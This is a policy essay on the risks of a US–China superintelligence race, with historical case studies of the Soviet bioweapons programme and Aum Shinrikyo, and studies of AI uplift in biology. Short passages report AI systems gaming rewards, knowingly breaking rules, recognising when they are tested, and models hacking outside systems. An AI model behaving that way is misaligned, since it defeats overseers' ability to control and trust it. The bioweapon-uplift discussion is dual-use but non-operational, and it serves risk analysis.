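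| Outcome for a state | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so a promise to hold back is worthless without a way to punish cheating. In the trust dilemma, a state prefers to hold back if its rival does too, and races only because it fears the rival will. With these scores, it should hold back if it is more than 50 per cent sure that its rival will. If it feared defeat more, and scored the last outcome (holding back while its rival races) at −2, it would need to be more than 80 per cent sure. A trust dilemma can therefore still end in a race, especially between countries that distrust each other.

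This is why Katzke and Futerman emphasize verification, which is each side's ability to check that the other is keeping an agreement. They think it could work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the economy. Past agreements were easiest to verify under those conditions.

That may be the weakest part of their case. The companies closest to superintelligence sell AI to the public, and they train their products in the same data centres that a race would use. Rendall and colleagues also expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make checking even harder.

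The ranking of outcomes is also disputable. A government that thought it could keep control of its system, and that the other side would not dare to attack, might well prefer winning to mutual restraint, and would then be in a prisoner's dilemma after all. Whether winning is worthwhile depends largely on the chance of losing control, which Katzke and Futerman decline to estimate. They do show that a government cannot consistently cite the power of superintelligence as a reason to race and then ignore that power when assessing the dangers.

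### The triple risk

Rendall and colleagues name a different set of three dangers: the United States could lose the race it had started, the race could set off a war, and humanity could lose control of the superintelligence. They treat dictatorship at home as an objection to Aschenbrenner's plan rather than as a separate danger. They are less certain about war than Katzke and Futerman because they argue from what is known about AI and states, while Katzke and Futerman work from premises they do not defend.

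They give several reasons why a preventive attack might never happen. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and politicians may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. Yet the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

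A race could also lead to war in less deliberate ways. Analysts can count missiles and aircraft, but their estimates of what an AI system can do are rough and often wrong. Two governments could therefore judge the balance of power differently and each go to war expecting to win. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims, so a race would add to the tension in a place where war is already possible.

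The danger of losing control starts with alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Developers often train a system by rewarding behaviour that they take as a sign of what they want, but capable systems find unintended ways to earn the reward, sometimes by knowingly breaking rules. Developers also learn little from good behaviour in training about why a system behaves well, and frontier systems can often tell when somebody is testing them. A superintelligence could harm people without hating them, for example by using up resources they need.

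Racing would leave less time to solve this problem and would draw money and researchers away from it. Secrecy would make public debate harder, and rivals would find it hard to work together on safety research. Rendall and colleagues also describe a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides for everybody when several disagree about whether a system is safe enough to build.

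Rendall and colleagues also quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who fear that officials in an AI race could follow the logic of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and accept a double-digit chance of losing control to avoid falling behind. That attitude produces the most dangerous races in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. But the slogan was never a policy, and neither superpower in the Cold War chose certain destruction over defeat.

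### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a way to restrain such a race. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Under their plan, a state that sees a rival trying to gain sole control of superintelligence sabotages the project. It might begin by covertly disrupting the training of a model, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. The three argue that because every major power can make this threat, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed, so none should try. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

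The comparison with nuclear deterrence makes the plan look better than it is. A nuclear power can wait until an enemy has attacked and then retaliate, but a state that relies on sabotage has to act on incomplete evidence before its rival finishes building superintelligence, and the target may turn out to be an ordinary commercial product.

Detection is the easier half of that task if it only means finding the data centres. Katzke and Futerman are probably right that nobody could hide a project of the necessary size. But satellite photographs of a data centre do not show what its computers are working on or whether its algorithms have improved. To learn that, a state would need spies inside the company or access to its networks.

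It is also unclear where the red line would lie. AI improves continuously, with no single event comparable to a missile launch, and the last stretch might be short. In Gan's 18-month scenario, AI takes about 15 months to get halfway to surpassing human scientists and only about 3 months to cover the rest. Gan assumed this acceleration rather than measured it. If the assumption is roughly right, a government that waited for clear proof would have a few weeks to confirm it, warn the other side and act. Setting the red line much earlier would mean threatening research that both countries do every day.

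The third problem is escalation, because bombing a data centre in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power. The threat deters only if it is believable, but a believable threat adds a new way for a nuclear war to start. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied to the proposal in 2025 with "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work".

Hendrycks and his co-authors anticipated some of this, and proposed that states agree on which AI projects are destabilising and which are acceptable, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. A defender could add that sabotage does not have to be certain to deter, because the chance of losing a data centre that cost billions is a reason for caution, and that a covert cyberattack is much less likely to start a war than a missile strike.

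These points are fair, and they suggest that sabotage could plausibly delay a slow, visible project. It looks much less reliable against a fast one, which is the case people worry about. Both proposed fixes also require rivals to discuss their most sensitive projects with each other. Governments that trusted each other enough to do that could probably agree to a verified limit on development instead.

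### What the Manhattan Project did when its rival fell away

Both sides of this argument invoke the Manhattan Project, which began because scientists feared a German bomb. Late in 1944, an American intelligence mission following the Allied armies found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close to building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project around the end of that year because his reason for joining no longer applied, but almost nobody followed him. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the first test took place in July, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

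The project had acquired other purposes by then. The United States was still at war with Japan, and Rotblat later recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say in 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Thousands of people had also spent years on a problem they were about to solve. Very few people could ask whether the project should continue, because it was so secret that Harry Truman learned its details only after he became president in April 1945.

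This history is some evidence that the United States would not slow down if it learned that China was not trying to build superintelligence. But it is only one case, from a world war, and the war with Japan gave the United States a reason to continue that has no equivalent today. American AI companies are also competing with one another, with a great deal of money at stake. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic, in a leaked prospectus for investors, set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

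### What the companies ask for and what they have promised

Some of the people developing AI have asked for help in slowing it down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement about the automation of AI research. The statement says that the companies believe they could be close to automating this research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. More than 1,200 people had signed by the end of the month, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026).

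The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing the whole field if that becomes necessary, but they did not call for a pause. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. This is testimony from inside the race that the pressure in the models is real, although people who sign such a statement are likely to be the more worried employees.

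The government's main response so far has been the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. On the same day, Trump ordered the federal government to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI", so the accord's title may mislead. The accord covers the companies' AI in general, not only some future system.

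It is one page long. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. It will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team will make sure that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check them.
4. An independent committee of the company's board will oversee the results.

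The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and nothing else binds the companies to it. It contains no penalties, does not require the companies to publish audit results, and leaves open whether any of this should become law. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". Basu describes Amodei as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, whereas in 2024 he advocated military superiority for democracies, although a person could consistently want democracies to be ahead and everybody to go slower.

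According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported that day that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Outside checks might be useful in such cases. The report fits the idea that racing makes companies less cautious, but it does not show that the executives dismissed the warnings because they feared a competitor.

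In November 2026 Gan applied the model of three racing laboratories to the accord and concluded that it would not slow them down, because it sets no limit on speed. In the race that carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, each laboratory puts 50 per cent of its computing power into research to make models more capable and 5 per cent into safety. If the audits led every laboratory to raise its safety share to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54 per cent, partly because the laboratories would also raise their research share to 75 per cent. With the same safety effort and a common rule on research, the chance would be about 4 per cent.

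Each laboratory bears only part of the danger its speed creates, and arriving early improves its chance of winning the market. A racing laboratory therefore accepts another month of delay only if that month removes 33 times as much danger as the laboratories would require if they decided together. If one of the three laboratories cut its research almost to nothing, the other two would reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 57 per cent.

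The 75 per cent chance of catastrophe comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the starting figure is 25 per cent instead, a common rule still reduces the chance, to about 4 per cent, but the ratio falls from 33 to about 7. The common rule in the baseline is also extreme, since it leaves only 0.06 per cent of computing power for research into better models. A milder rule that delayed the laboratories by no more than a year would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 per cent.

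The larger problem is that the model's three laboratories are all American, and Gan leaves out the effect on foreign competitors, including China. Even the milder rule would delay the American laboratories by a year. If the American lead is only some months, a Chinese developer that kept going could be ahead by the end of that year. Aschenbrenner would see this as a reason to reject the rule, and Katzke and Futerman would see it as a reason to include China in it.

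At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Such channels could stop an accident from turning into a confrontation, but they do not limit what either side builds. Less than a week after the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

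Some useful measures do not require an agreement. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it was safer if Soviet weapons had them too. Rendall and colleagues propose treating alignment research the same way. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share whatever it learns about preventing that. A racing rival might still decide that it had no time to apply the research.

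## The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme

In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons, and about two years later the Soviet Union decided to massively expand its own programme. Opponents of an AI race hope that if one government holds back, its rival will too, which did not happen in this case. The Soviet programme combined new biotechnology, a closed government and weapons of mass destruction. Defectors, former officials and Soviet documents have since revealed much about it, so the combined argument can be checked against events.

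### A ban and a secret expansion

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme, and by the end of 1972 it had destroyed its stocks. Britain, which had also given up such weapons, proposed a treaty against them, which the Soviet Union opposed until 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. But American and Soviet negotiators had removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection from the British draft, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). Milton Leitenberg, a University of Maryland researcher, wrote the standard history of the programme with the biologist Raymond Zilinskas.

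At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved the expansion of the country's biological weapons programme. The programme had begun in 1928, when no other country had one, so it did not start as an arms race. But Soviet scientists later learned a great deal from the United States. Leitenberg found that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the American programme before 1969, and that the Pentagon had carelessly published technical details of its weapons.

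The ministries of defence, agriculture and health all ran facilities, as did Biopreparat, a new and supposedly civilian organisation. According to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, Biopreparat managed a secret effort called Ferment, which aimed to use genetic engineering to develop pathogens that had never existed in nature. The whole programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, and a testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight factories were ready to start production if the leadership expected a major war with the United States. According to one review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the programme employed up to 65,000 people between 1928 and 1992.

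Genetic engineering was then only just becoming possible. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, explains that Soviet planners wanted bacteria and viruses more useful to an army than natural ones. The programme had money, thousands of scientists and almost two decades, but Leitenberg reports that as late as 1990 its stockpiles still contained no genetically modified strains. This is evidence against the idea that a new biological technique quickly makes mass destruction easy, though today's tools are far cheaper and more precise. The stockpiles also contained only what the military had adopted, so the laboratories may have been further ahead.

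### Why Moscow did not stop

One explanation is that Soviet leaders did not believe Nixon. They were about to hide a large programme behind a treaty, and could easily imagine the Americans doing the same. The FBI and the US Army had also been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons since 1965. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to claim that a covert American offensive programme was continuing. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971. The messages stopped by the middle of that year, a few months before the Central Committee's decision.

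Leitenberg has given different answers about how much this deception mattered. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), he and Zilinskas suggested in their history of the programme that it may have caused a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax production. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded that it had not affected the decision to violate the Convention. He had interviewed former Soviet officials and senior scientists from the programme, and he noted that the deception does not appear in the available Central Committee papers and that Soviet intelligence never found the supposed American programme.

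The two views are partly compatible, since false reports could have enlarged one part of the programme without causing the whole expansion. But the evidence for the later view is limited, because the Central Committee papers date from 1986 to 1992 and would not necessarily record the reasons for a decision taken in 1971, and the officials were recalling events from long before. Nobody has shown that the deception affected the programme, though it may have.

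There is better evidence that institutional interest sustained the programme. Leitenberg identifies a small group that kept it going: senior figures in the Academy of Sciences, a directorate of the General Staff, and officials of the commission that oversaw the arms industry. The programme continued after the rivalry that was supposed to justify it had ended. By November 1986 the leadership was discussing a plan to destroy the stockpiles but keep everything else. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Politburo documents show that Gorbachev knew about it, but he repeatedly denied it existed. He was losing control of the country and depended on hard-liners, and military officials also habitually lied to him.

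Boris Yeltsin, who led Russia after the Soviet Union broke up, promised to abolish the programme and dismiss the officials who had run it, but did neither. Britain and the United States concluded that it was still running in September 1992, when the Cold War was over and Russia was negotiating for Western aid.

The lack of inspections explains how the Soviet Union could cheat for so long, but not why it wanted to. Without inspections, Moscow also could not check whether the Americans had stopped. Stricter terms might have kept the Soviet Union out of the treaty, since its policy in those years was to refuse on-site inspection of its military facilities.

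These explanations have different implications for other arms races. If disbelief was the main cause, Moscow was in something like a trust dilemma, and inspections in both countries might have stopped the race. If the programme's own managers were the main cause, inspections could have exposed it, but the managers would still have had their reasons for wanting it. The programme's military purpose fits fear of an American biological attack only loosely. Its weapons could not reach the United States, apart from Alaska, so Leitenberg infers that the targets would have been in Europe and China. The Soviet Union could also have answered an American attack with nuclear weapons. Disbelief may well have helped the programme's supporters win the argument in 1971, but it cannot explain why they continued to prevail for the next twenty years.

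### The leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg). At least 68 people died, according to a summary by EPFL, a Swiss university, but the true number remains unknown. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

Inhaled anthrax usually kills within days unless doctors treat it promptly with the right antibiotics. The military did not tell even the local health authorities what they were dealing with. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* points out that the health authorities might have saved more lives if they had known.

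News of the outbreak reached the West that autumn. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, American analysts then reviewed satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring and found signs of a serious accident. There had been roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and the Soviet defence minister had visited the city. But a natural outbreak that alarmed the army could also have explained these signs. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who studied the case for years, at first found the Soviet account plausible.

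In 1992 Yeltsin admitted that military activity had caused the outbreak, and Russia let Meselson and other scientists investigate. The team visited in June 1992 and August 1993. The KGB had seized the hospital records, according to *Anthrax in USSR* (2011), so the researchers went door to door and asked families about the dead. Meselson recalls in Brickley's profile *Matthew Meselson* that the team did not know how people would react, but nobody threw them out and "everybody gave them tea and cake".

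The team then worked out where each victim had been and published the results in *Science* as *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994). Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died of anthrax farther south along the same line. The zone matched the direction of a northerly wind that had blown shortly before the outbreak. Contaminated meat would not have killed people and animals along a straight line downwind of the facility. Some Russian officials still blame contaminated meat, according to The National Interest's *The Story of the Deadly Anthrax Outbreak*.

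The Soviet government could not admit the 1979 accident at Compound 19 without also admitting that it was violating the Convention, because an honest inquiry would have had to establish what the facility was making. It lied about both, and the programme continued. Outsiders could not see the programme, so they could not correct it. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a laboratory director at Biopreparat, defected to Britain and revealed that the programme was ten times larger than American and British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

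An American accident a decade earlier had helped to change policy. In March 1968, thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah after a trial of nerve agent. The army avoided accepting responsibility, but newspapers and members of Congress pursued the matter, and the scandal added to the pressure for the review that led to Nixon's renunciation. American secrecy also did harm, since officials ran the deception after 1969 without the rest of the government knowing, but other officials discovered the operation and stopped it in under two years. The comparison shows how public scrutiny can turn an accident into a reason to change policy, though two countries are too few to show that democracies are generally safer.

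### Weapons that nobody used in war

A sceptic could reply that the outcome was not very catastrophic. A closed government spent decades on the largest biological weapons programme in history, in breach of a treaty, but never used the weapons in a war. The programme's worst known accident killed dozens of people. The chaos of the 1990s also did less harm than many people expected. More than half of Biopreparat's scientific staff left after 1991, yet Leitenberg found that virtually none of the programme's weapons or knowledge appears to have spread to other countries.

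This is a serious objection. It shows that a government can build weapons of mass destruction for decades without using them, and that a state's collapse does not necessarily put them in other hands. It is weaker evidence of what would have happened in the war the programme was meant for, because that war never came. The leaders who were ready to start mass production might have used the weapons, or fear of nuclear retaliation might have stopped them.

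The Sverdlovsk accident could also have been worse. Anthrax rarely passes from one person to another, so the outbreak was limited to those exposed to the spores. But the programme worked on viruses too, and a contagious one could have spread far beyond the city. Even then, the epidemic would most likely have been a global catastrophe rather than an existential one, and nothing in the historical record suggests that the Soviet weapons could have caused human extinction. The case is much stronger evidence that weak checks let a dangerous programme continue than that such programmes end in permanent disaster.

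### Present allegations

In its annual report on treaty compliance, the US State Department (2025) assessed that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes and are violating the Convention. It accused Iran of still intending to do research for offensive purposes, and expressed concern about Chinese military research on toxins. It added that China can probably use publicly available AI tools to advance work with possible weapons applications.

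The State Department believes Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it. It cites costly renovations at a Defence Ministry institute in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, where Soviet scientists once worked on turning viruses into weapons, though nobody can tell from building work alone what happens inside a laboratory. Leitenberg was more cautious in 2014, concluding that outsiders could not know whether an offensive programme continued in the three main military laboratories, because these remained closed to them.

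Russia rejects such charges. When Washington published an earlier edition in 2021, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman complained of a "lack of any conclusive evidence", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* also criticised the 2020 edition for offering little evidence. The State Department classifies some of its information, so outsiders cannot judge the whole case. American assessments have erred in both directions. Intelligence agencies badly underestimated the Soviet programme, but in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly over biological weapons that Iraq did not have.

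In February 2026, five governments made a more specific accusation. They announced in their *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) that laboratory analyses had found a toxin from South American frogs in samples from Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024. They judged that poisoning was highly likely to have killed him. Reuters (2026) reported that Moscow dismissed the claim as propaganda.

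The five governments alleged breaches of both the chemical and the biological weapons conventions. The Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026) observed that they took the matter up only under the chemical one. A practical reason is that the chemical treaty has a permanent organisation with inspectors and a network of laboratories, while the biological treaty has nothing comparable. If the allegation is true, it shows a willingness to break the rules, but killing one prisoner with a toxin is very different from running a programme for mass killing.

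### The talks on verification

Checking compliance with the Convention is difficult even when governments cooperate. The treaty bans biological agents held without a peaceful justification, so whether an activity is legal often depends on its purpose. A laboratory that grows a dangerous microbe may be developing a vaccine or a weapon. The International Science Council (2025) therefore proposes treating verification as a process of judging compliance rather than a yes-or-no test. Regular checks would build confidence in honest states and deter cheating, and separate procedures would cover the investigation of suspicious events.

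Russia's experience in the 1990s suggests that access depends heavily on what the host gets in return. American and European programmes paid to convert former Biopreparat and agriculture ministry plants to civilian work, so their staff got inside and could confirm that the plants were doing legitimate research and business. Russia's military biological facilities had less need of foreign money and more to hide. Russia agreed with Britain and the United States in September 1992 to open them, but its negotiators then stalled until the talks ended in 1996.

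Negotiations on a binding inspection system collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Members of the Convention did not seriously return to the subject until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group works by consensus, so any member can block the result. Richard Guthrie describes its August 2026 session day by day in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). By the end of the session, the delegations had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text.

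That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because several delegations went back on the first day on wording they had accepted in informal talks, and every agreed paragraph lapses if the whole report fails. The chair also set aside some of the hardest disputes, including how far later decisions should require consensus. Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the draft in recent sessions, and the United States questioned language about making verification legally binding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes another, older dispute over trade, in which some states want easier access to biological technology and others insist on their right to refuse exports.

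The American position is awkward because Washington also wants stronger enforcement. In March 2026, Under Secretary of State DiNanno (2026) told senators in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* that the government was trying to create an AI verification system for the Convention "in the very near term". AI might help by comparing scientific papers, purchases and satellite images with a government's declarations. But the Soviet programme hid behind real civilian institutions. Software cannot reveal the purpose of work in a closed laboratory if no data about that work leave the building, so people would still have to inspect sites in person.

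The working group's last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. That day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that biological weapons could cause a catastrophe from which the world might never recover, and said the treaty provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). A successful session would not immediately provide one. The draft would create one body to advise on science and another to promote cooperation, but for verification it proposes only a further working group, which would still have to decide what to check and whether the rules should be binding.

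## Aum Shinrikyo's weapons, and what AI would change for a small group

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s with a small team of its own members, whereas the Soviet programme had a government's money and thousands of scientists. The sect failed, and killed people with nerve gas instead. Investigators have never uncovered a larger biological weapons programme outside a government, so the sect's failure is a natural starting point for asking what AI would change.

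### A rich sect with a few scientists

Aum grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist, opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia, according to Philipp Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Asahara taught at first that his followers could prevent an apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary election, in which Aum spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. By then its inner circle had murdered a member who wanted to leave, and a lawyer and his wife and baby son.

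Much of the detail about the weapons comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his team interviewed leading members of the group, some of them on death row. Japanese investigators had asked much less about the biological weapons, which had apparently hurt nobody.

Aum spent millions of dollars on its chemical and biological weapons. The head of the biological work had studied virology at the doctoral level, and another senior member was a medical doctor. The group made serious attempts with two biological agents, the toxin that causes botulism and the bacterium that causes anthrax.

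The botulinum work produced an estimated 450 tonnes of yellow liquid that did not harm mice. One member reportedly fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but did not become ill. In 1990 members sprayed the liquid from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace, and nobody noticed. In 1993 they released what they hoped was anthrax from the roof of one of their buildings. Neighbours complained about the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the Tokyo attack two years later. The bacteria were a type used in vaccines, and several members who breathed them in had no ill effects.

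Aum was much more successful with sarin, a nerve agent. In June 1994 it released the gas at night in Matsumoto, killing eight people (one of whom died years later) and injuring hundreds. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on the Tokyo underground. Thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

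### Why the biology failed

Danzig thinks the main difference between the sect's chemical and biological efforts was the kind of skill they needed. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but that with bacteria, "You need to have a hands-on feel". Researchers call this tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by practice and find hard to write down. The sect's virologist had little of it for bacteria, which are quite different from viruses.

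The sect was also badly run. Its projects followed Asahara's whims, and members lost interest when a technical problem proved hard. When the police arrested three leaders over a land purchase in 1990, the others expected a raid and dismantled the weapons facilities. The biological work did not properly resume until 1992. Fear of being traced also limited what the sect could obtain and whom it could ask for help.

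The sect's judgement was even worse, as it mass-produced its products without any sign that they worked. Some members travelled to Serbia to search the inventor Nikola Tesla's archive for plans for an earthquake machine. After the repeated failures, Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

Bleek concludes that if Aum had overcome any one of its obstacles, another would probably have stopped it. But he also thinks much of the failure came from bungling, which a future group might avoid.

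The anthrax letters sent to American journalists and senators in 2001 killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at a US Army laboratory, who killed himself before he could be charged. A scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove that he sent them. If the FBI was right, one expert carried out a deadly anthrax attack, which Aum had failed to do despite its wealth.

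Bostrom's calculation about easily made weapons left open how many capable people would want to use one. Aum's case does not settle that either, but the sect did recruit a doctor and people with scientific training who were willing to kill strangers. It lacked competence, which AI might supply.

AI could plausibly help with some of Aum's problems more than others. A model can explain a technique at any hour and find a mistake in a plan. It could also let a group manage with fewer specialists, which would leave fewer people who might reveal the plan. But a conversation with a commercial model leaves a record with the company that runs it, which is a new problem for anyone trying to stay hidden. Good advice also wouldn't have helped much if Asahara had ignored it, as he ignored the evidence of his own failures.

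### Knowledge on paper

AI models now score higher than most specialists on written tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems.

A harder question is whether people without training can use that knowledge. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to security, with up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Some novices had only the internet, and others also had AI models. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. The researchers had scores from experts using only the internet for four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them.

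The models often did better alone than novices did using them, so the novices were sometimes making the answers worse. That gap could close as people get used to AI, or matter less as models do more of the work themselves. Still, the experiment took place entirely on a screen, so it didn't test whether participants could do laboratory work such as keeping cells alive.

### A trial in a real laboratory

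The best laboratory evidence comes from a trial that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. In one group, 76 people could use the internet but not AI, while the other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous biology questions switched off. Earlier laboratory studies of this kind had been short or had involved ten people or fewer.

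The participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions, about a month of full-time work. Their tasks represented stages in building a virus from its genetic sequence, but they worked with a harmless virus used in gene therapy. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

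Almost everyone failed, with or without AI:

| Share completing the three central tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Average forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people succeeded in one group and five in the other, so the trial shows no benefit from AI but cannot rule one out. With so few successes, it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

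Other measures suggest AI did help somewhat. In the AI group, 69 per cent learned to grow cells reliably, against 55 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the four main tasks, and 21 of them were reached by a larger share of the AI group than of the others. Hong and colleagues combined the results after the trial and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

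Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because much of the work is easier to show than to describe. The AI group became less confident in the models during the trial, while the group barred from using AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The trial was easier than reality in one way, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials and split the work into separate, simplified tasks. It was harder in other ways, because participants could not study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, and they had eight weeks, while Aum had years. The models tested are also well over a year old now.

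### Bad hands or bad advice

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models, and found that much of the trouble had started at the computer. Many readers had taken the trial as proof that hands-on skill was the barrier.

They looked at the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them (21 per cent) finished the task, which made the bench work look very hard. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, which raises the success rate to 41 per cent. The models had often given wrong advice, and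 Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

This weakens the claim that skill alone explains the result, but it doesn't show that a newer model would have led to success, because the people who chose correctly may have been more able. If all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had received good advice and then done as well at the bench as those 29, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is optimistic and covers only one task, which came before producing the virus. Only a new trial with current models could show how far the improvement carries over to the bench.

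### What the sceptics doubt

The historical record so far supports sceptics. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that, after Aum, several senior American figures predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. No terrorist has killed thousands of people with any of these weapons. Many scientists also think existing precautions are enough, according to *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review.

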